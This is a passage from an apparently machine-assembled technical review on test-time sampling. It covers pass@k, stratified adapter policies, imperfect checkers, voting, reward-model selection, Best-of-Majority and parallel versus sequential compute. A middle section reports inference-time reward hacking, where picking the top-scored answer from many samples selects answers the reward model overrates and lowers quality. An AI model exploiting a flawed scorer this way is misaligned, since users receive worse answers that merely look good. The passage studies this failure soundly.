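| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.1% / 78.6% | 47.1% / 77.0% | 45.9% / 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.1% / 83.0% | 61.0% / 81.5% | 59.6% / 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7% / 77.4% | 52.9% / 78.0% | 49.9% / 78.9% |

Evolution strategies gave a higher pass@32 than GRPO in every row, but some of this lead has little to do with reasoning. For the first three models, two of the six tasks (GPQA and CSQA) are multiple-choice tests. GPQA has four options per question, so random guessing would score 99.99% at pass@32. A model can therefore improve its score just by varying the letter it picks. Without these two tests, evolution strategies still lead GRPO by about 1 to 3 points at pass@32.

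Another possible explanation is that evolution strategies simply changed the models' behaviour less. Models trained this way had a lower pass@1 than those trained with GRPO in every row, and the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 fell below its starting value. Stopping GRPO earlier or using a lower learning rate, which helped in the F-GRPO experiments, might preserve just as much coverage. To test this, researchers would need to compare models with the same pass@1.

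Ba and colleagues also split training between the two methods. For the distilled model, evolution strategies followed by GRPO gave 52.3% at pass@1, close to the best result, and 79.2% at pass@32, the best result. With Llama, the same order gave 76.5% at pass@32, lower than GRPO alone. None of these tests went beyond 32 tries, so they don't show what happens at the large values of k where base models usually catch up.

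### One answer from each of several policies

Ba and colleagues also show why a group of different models can be better than one. If the models solve a problem with probabilities p_1 to p_k, one answer from each succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_k)

Drawing one answer from each of k models is at least as likely to produce a correct answer as drawing k answers from a single model with the same average success rate, and it is more likely whenever the models' success rates differ. Suppose one of five models always solves a problem and the other four never do. One answer from each is certain to include a correct one, while five draws from a single model that succeeds a fifth of the time include a correct one only 67% of the time.

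Evolution strategies merge what they learn from the copies into one model, so the user no longer has several models to sample from. Mahajan and colleagues keep their stratified policies separate, as the five small sets of extra weights, called adapters, described earlier. If each adapter specialised fully in a different one of five kinds of solution, taking one answer from each would always give all five kinds, which five independent samples from one policy rarely do.

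During training, each of the five adapters writes one answer to the same problem. If m of the answers are correct, the trainer picks one of the correct ones at random and gives it a credit of 1 − m/5. The other answers get nothing. An adapter earns 0.8 for solving a problem that the others all failed, but at most 0.2 for one that three others also solved. This encourages the adapters to specialise without explicitly rewarding variety.

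For comparison, Mahajan and colleagues trained a single policy with the same rule. With one policy, the rule optimizes a mixture of pass@2 to pass@5, so this baseline was already trained for several tries. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Task | Pass@5, one policy → five | Pass@1, one policy → five |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 95.5% → 99.7% | 93.4% → 32.5% |
| Knights and knaves (logic puzzles) | 90.6% → 93.2% | 56.8% → 39.8% |
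| Sudoku | 74.2% → 80.3% | 40.9% → 34.6% |
| GSM-Symbolic (word problems) | 85.5% → 90.4% | 52.1% → 56.6% |

The variety is clearly useful on Sudoku. Each puzzle has only one solution, so the adapters differ in which puzzles they solve. When each adapter gave its most likely answer, exactly one of the five was right on 44% of the puzzles, and all five were right on only 6%. Five samples from the best single adapter solved 46% to 48% of the puzzles, far fewer than the five adapters solved together with one sample each.

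The evidence is weaker on the other tasks. On knights and knaves, a single adapter five times larger reached 92.5%, so extra parameters could account for most of the gain. On GSM-Symbolic, the single policy collapsed late in training in two of the three runs, and the table uses versions from before the collapse. The adapters didn't collapse, which may be a separate advantage.

The gain on Sudoku also depends on the details of training. Under Tang and colleagues' rule, which credits an answer only if it is the sole correct one, the gain was 2.5 points instead of 6.1. With eight adapters and eight tries, it was 2.2 points. Five policies trained separately did worse than the stratified policies, which were trained jointly with the same total computation.

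A user who asks only once gets an answer from one specialised adapter, and this lowered pass@1 on three of the four tasks. The system also has to use each adapter exactly once. When Mahajan and colleagues instead picked an adapter at random for each of the five answers, pass@5 was lower than with the single policy on three of the four tasks.

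## How much of the benefit survives without a perfect checker?

Pass@k measures the benefit of sampling only for users who have a perfect checker. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right twice. If it writes each answer as a formal proof, a proof checker accepts the two correct ones and rejects the other 98. A majority vote will almost certainly fail, because any wrong answer that appears three times will beat the correct one. Brown and colleagues found many mathematics problems for which 10,000 samples included some correct answers but too few to win a vote.

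If a scorer accepts both correct answers but also 5% of the bad ones, about five bad answers remain alongside the two correct ones. A random pick from these is correct about 32% of the time. That is far better than the 2% chance with a single sample, but it loses two-thirds of the benefit of a perfect checker.

Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the number of wrong answers the scorer accepts grows in proportion to the number of correct ones. A user who samples until the scorer accepts an answer gets a correct one with probability 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or 29%, no matter how many samples the budget allows.

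### When wrong answers pass the tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit for code. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem, kept those that passed the original unit tests, and ran them through a much larger set of tests. The weaker the model, the more often these programs failed the larger set. Some models could not have matched a single answer from GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. Problems with poor tests caused most of the effect.

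A checker that accepts some wrong answers does the most damage on hard problems. With the scorer that accepts 5% of wrong answers, 95% of accepted answers are correct on a problem the model solves half the time, but only 2% are correct on one it solves once in a thousand tries. Extra attempts add accepted answers mostly on hard problems, so many of the added answers are wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero. The models date from 2024, but the arithmetic holds for any model whose checker accepts wrong answers.

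### The best policy depends on the selector

The table uses the earlier question, where A is right with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. It compares always saying A with the best policy for three tries, under four ways of choosing from three samples.

| How the final answer is chosen | Always saying A | Saying A 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 60% | 88% |
| Scorer that is right 80% of the time when both answers appear | 60% | 73% |
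| Majority vote | 60% | 52% |
| Random pick | 60% | 51% |

With the 80% scorer, a little under half of the 28-point gain survives. The varied policy beats always answering A only if the scorer chooses correctly more than about 62% of the time. A majority vote removes most of the variety, and with enough votes the varied policy returns A every time.

Voting also changes which problems are worth training on. If a problem has one right and one wrong answer, a majority vote over three answers is correct with probability p²(3 − 2p), where p is the chance that one answer is correct. The slope of this formula is 6p(1 − p), so a small gain in p improves the vote's accuracy 25 times as much on a problem the model solves half the time as on one it solves 1% of the time. For pass@3, the same gain has about four times as much effect on the harder problem.

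A policy trained for voting should concentrate on the answer most likely to be right, but variety among its wrong answers still helps. If a model is right 40% of the time, a large vote will nearly always pick the wrong answer when the model's wrong answers are all the same, and the right answer when no wrong answer gets more than 10%.

Tang and colleagues tried majority voting as a training target, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the MATH dataset and votes among four answers. The model did slightly better than one with ordinary training on the training problems, both on single answers and on votes, but slightly worse on the test problems. The variant that subtracts the group's average credit did slightly better on the test problems, but only once the model had moved far from its starting point. With a 70-billion-parameter model on the harder HARP problems, all the methods performed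 about equally well. One would expect small differences, since ordinary training already raises the correct answer's share of the vote.

### Reward models get worse as samples increase

The 5% scorer makes mistakes at a fixed rate, but best-of-k with a reward model picks the answer with the highest score, and an unusually high score may itself be a mistake. The more answers there are to choose from, the more likely the reward model is to overrate a bad one.

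In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured this effect by sampling answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and picking the one that a reward model scored highest. On grade-school arithmetic, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

One remedy is to penalise unusual answers. A small network is trained to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, and a large prediction error is treated as a sign that the score may be unreliable. Subtracting this error from the reward gave 81.1% on arithmetic with 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard it gave only 11.0%, while ignoring the reward and picking the answer with the smallest error gave 22.1%, so using the reward apparently made the choice of answers worse there. These experiments used small models, and a stronger reward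 model might stay reliable over more samples.

Noisy training data makes the problem worse. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a result by Dubois and colleagues that best-of-k declined beyond 16 samples when 25% of the preference labels were wrong, which is about how often human annotators disagree. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also found larger declines with noisy labels and with less training data. In some cases, quality fell from the first extra samples.

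This is a risk for methods such as InfAlign, whose exp(10u) reward gives most of the weight to the answers the reward model ranks highest.

### Best-of-Majority

Voting fails when the correct answer is rare, and reward models fail on strange answers. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) combines the two so that each compensates for the other's weakness. In the paper's setting, a system draws N samples but may submit only k different answers, and succeeds if any of them is correct.

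Voting submits the k most common answers. If at least k wrong answers are each more common than the correct one, all the submissions are wrong, and a larger N makes this more certain. Weighting the votes by reward can fail in the same way. Ranking by reward alone fails on rare answers instead, because a larger N turns up more of them that the reward model overrates.

Best-of-Majority has three steps:

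1. Draw N samples and group those with the same final answer.
2. Discard every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold α.
3. Submit the k remaining answers with the highest rewards.

The threshold works because a reward model can have a low average error and still be badly wrong about rare answers. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the average squared error, ε², is 0.001. The reward model's score can be off by at most √(0.001/0.015), or about 0.26, for an answer that makes up 1.5% of samples, but by the full 1 for an answer that appears once in 10,000 samples.

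Let q be the probability that the model gives the correct answer, and δ the reward model's error on that answer. Di and colleagues prove that, with α = 3q/4 and enough samples, the chance that all k submissions are wrong is at most about

δ + c · √(ε²/(q·k))

where c is a constant. The second term shrinks as k grows, because the reward model would have to overrate k different wrong answers to keep the correct one out. They also prove that no method can improve on this in the worst case, except in the constant. Unlike the other two rules, Best-of-Majority doesn't get worse as N increases.

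However, the guarantee requires roughly 8,700 samples if q is 2%, ε² is 0.001 and k is 1. It also assumes a single correct answer and a threshold based on q, which nobody knows in advance.

Di and colleagues tested the rule with Qwen3-4B and a 7-billion-parameter reward model for mathematics. The table shows the share of MATH-500 problems solved.

| Rule | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
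| Most common answers | 86.4% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| Highest rewards | 83.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.5% | 86.8% | 89.6% | 90.2% |

The gain over voting at k = 1 is two problems out of 500, and the researchers tried several thresholds on these same problems. The results at large N are better evidence. On AIME 2024, ranking by reward tended to get worse between 100 and 2,000 samples, while Best-of-Majority stayed roughly level and beat both other rules from 200 samples on.

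A policy meant for this rule shouldn't spread its answers too thinly, because a correct answer below the threshold never reaches the reward model.

### What simple selectors recover

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several selectors on the same saved answers. Five low-cost reasoning models each wrote three programs for each of 100 competition problems, giving 500 sets of three.

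| How the program is chosen | Correct submissions out of 500 |
|---|---|
| A single attempt, no selection | 419 |
| The same model reads all three and picks one | 376 |
| The same, but keeping the first program if the model returns no usable choice | 437 |
| The program that passes the most public examples | 453 |
| A perfect selector | 457 |

Testing programs on the public examples, the few sample inputs and outputs printed with each problem, is an incomplete check, but it recovered 34 of the 38 extra successes that a perfect selector would have gained. Asking the model to judge its own programs did worse than a single attempt, mostly because the judging step often returned no usable choice.

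Mathematics problems have no such examples. Voting gave 182 correct answers on 292 sets, and a model judge with a fallback gave 186, a difference that could be due to chance. Qwen3-Next produced a correct answer to 38 of 60 problems, but after judging it submitted a correct answer to only 30, one fewer than with a single attempt.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, using three attempts and a judge raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 46 to 52 of the 60 mathematics problems, at about 18 cents per problem at peak prices. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one attempt each, at about 10 cents per problem, so using a better model can be both cheaper and more accurate than sampling a weaker one several times.

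### Several attempts or one long one?

The same computation could instead go into a single longer attempt, which avoids choosing between separate runs. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that extra computation must eventually go into longer attempts, because solving each additional hard problem often takes exponentially more parallel samples.

Experiments disagree about whether independent or sequential sampling works better. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent answers with a chain in which the model sees its earlier work and answers again. For the same number of answers, independent sampling did better on AIME 2025 and on programming problems. The gap remained when both methods used a perfect selector. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant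 text to the prompt didn't hurt performance, so input length doesn't explain the gap. The main cause seems to be that models explored less after seeing an earlier answer. They reasoned more briefly and often repeated the same solution.

That comparison didn't give both methods equal computation, because the later answers in a chain were shorter. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) matched the number of tokens and forced the model to use its full budget. In that test, repeated refinement beat parallel voting by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The test covered one model and budgets of at most 16,000 tokens.

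In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison at the UK AI Security Institute. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per task. The budget could go to a single run or be split equally among ten.

| Benchmark | One long run | Any of ten shorter runs |
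|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

These scores count a task as solved if any submitted answer is correct, so they assume a perfect selector. The gains were largest on the two benchmarks where a user would find it hardest to tell which answer is right. On the other three, where programs can check the work, the gains were 3 to 6 points.

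Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, although the test had only twelve problems. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models often make better use of a long run, so independent restarts add less.

### Parallel sampling in products

Developers sell parallel sampling, usually as a premium setting. Doshi (2025) wrote in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* that Google's Deep Think mode reasons about several hypotheses in parallel. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists a score of 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for the February 2026 version, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The two systems differ in both model version and computation, so parallel reasoning may explain only part of the gap.

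OpenAI has described its Pro models in similar terms. A comment on the LessWrong post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* quotes the company's GPT-5 system card, which describes the Pro version as the ordinary reasoning model with a setting that uses parallel computation. OpenAI therefore relied on the ordinary model's safety results instead of repeating the tests. That is reasonable if the selection step leaves the model's behaviour much the same, but a selector can favour answers that a single sample would rarely give. The website 4o4-ai quotes a nearly identical description of GPT-5.5 Pro.

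The gain from a Pro setting can be modest. The Decoder's *OpenAI paper reveals three GPT-5.6 Pro models breaking with single top-tier strategy* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Pro completed 31.5% of the multi-step analyses in one benchmark, while the standard Sol completed 28.7%. The quoted descriptions of Deep Think and the Pro models don't explain how each system chooses among its parallel attempts or combines them.
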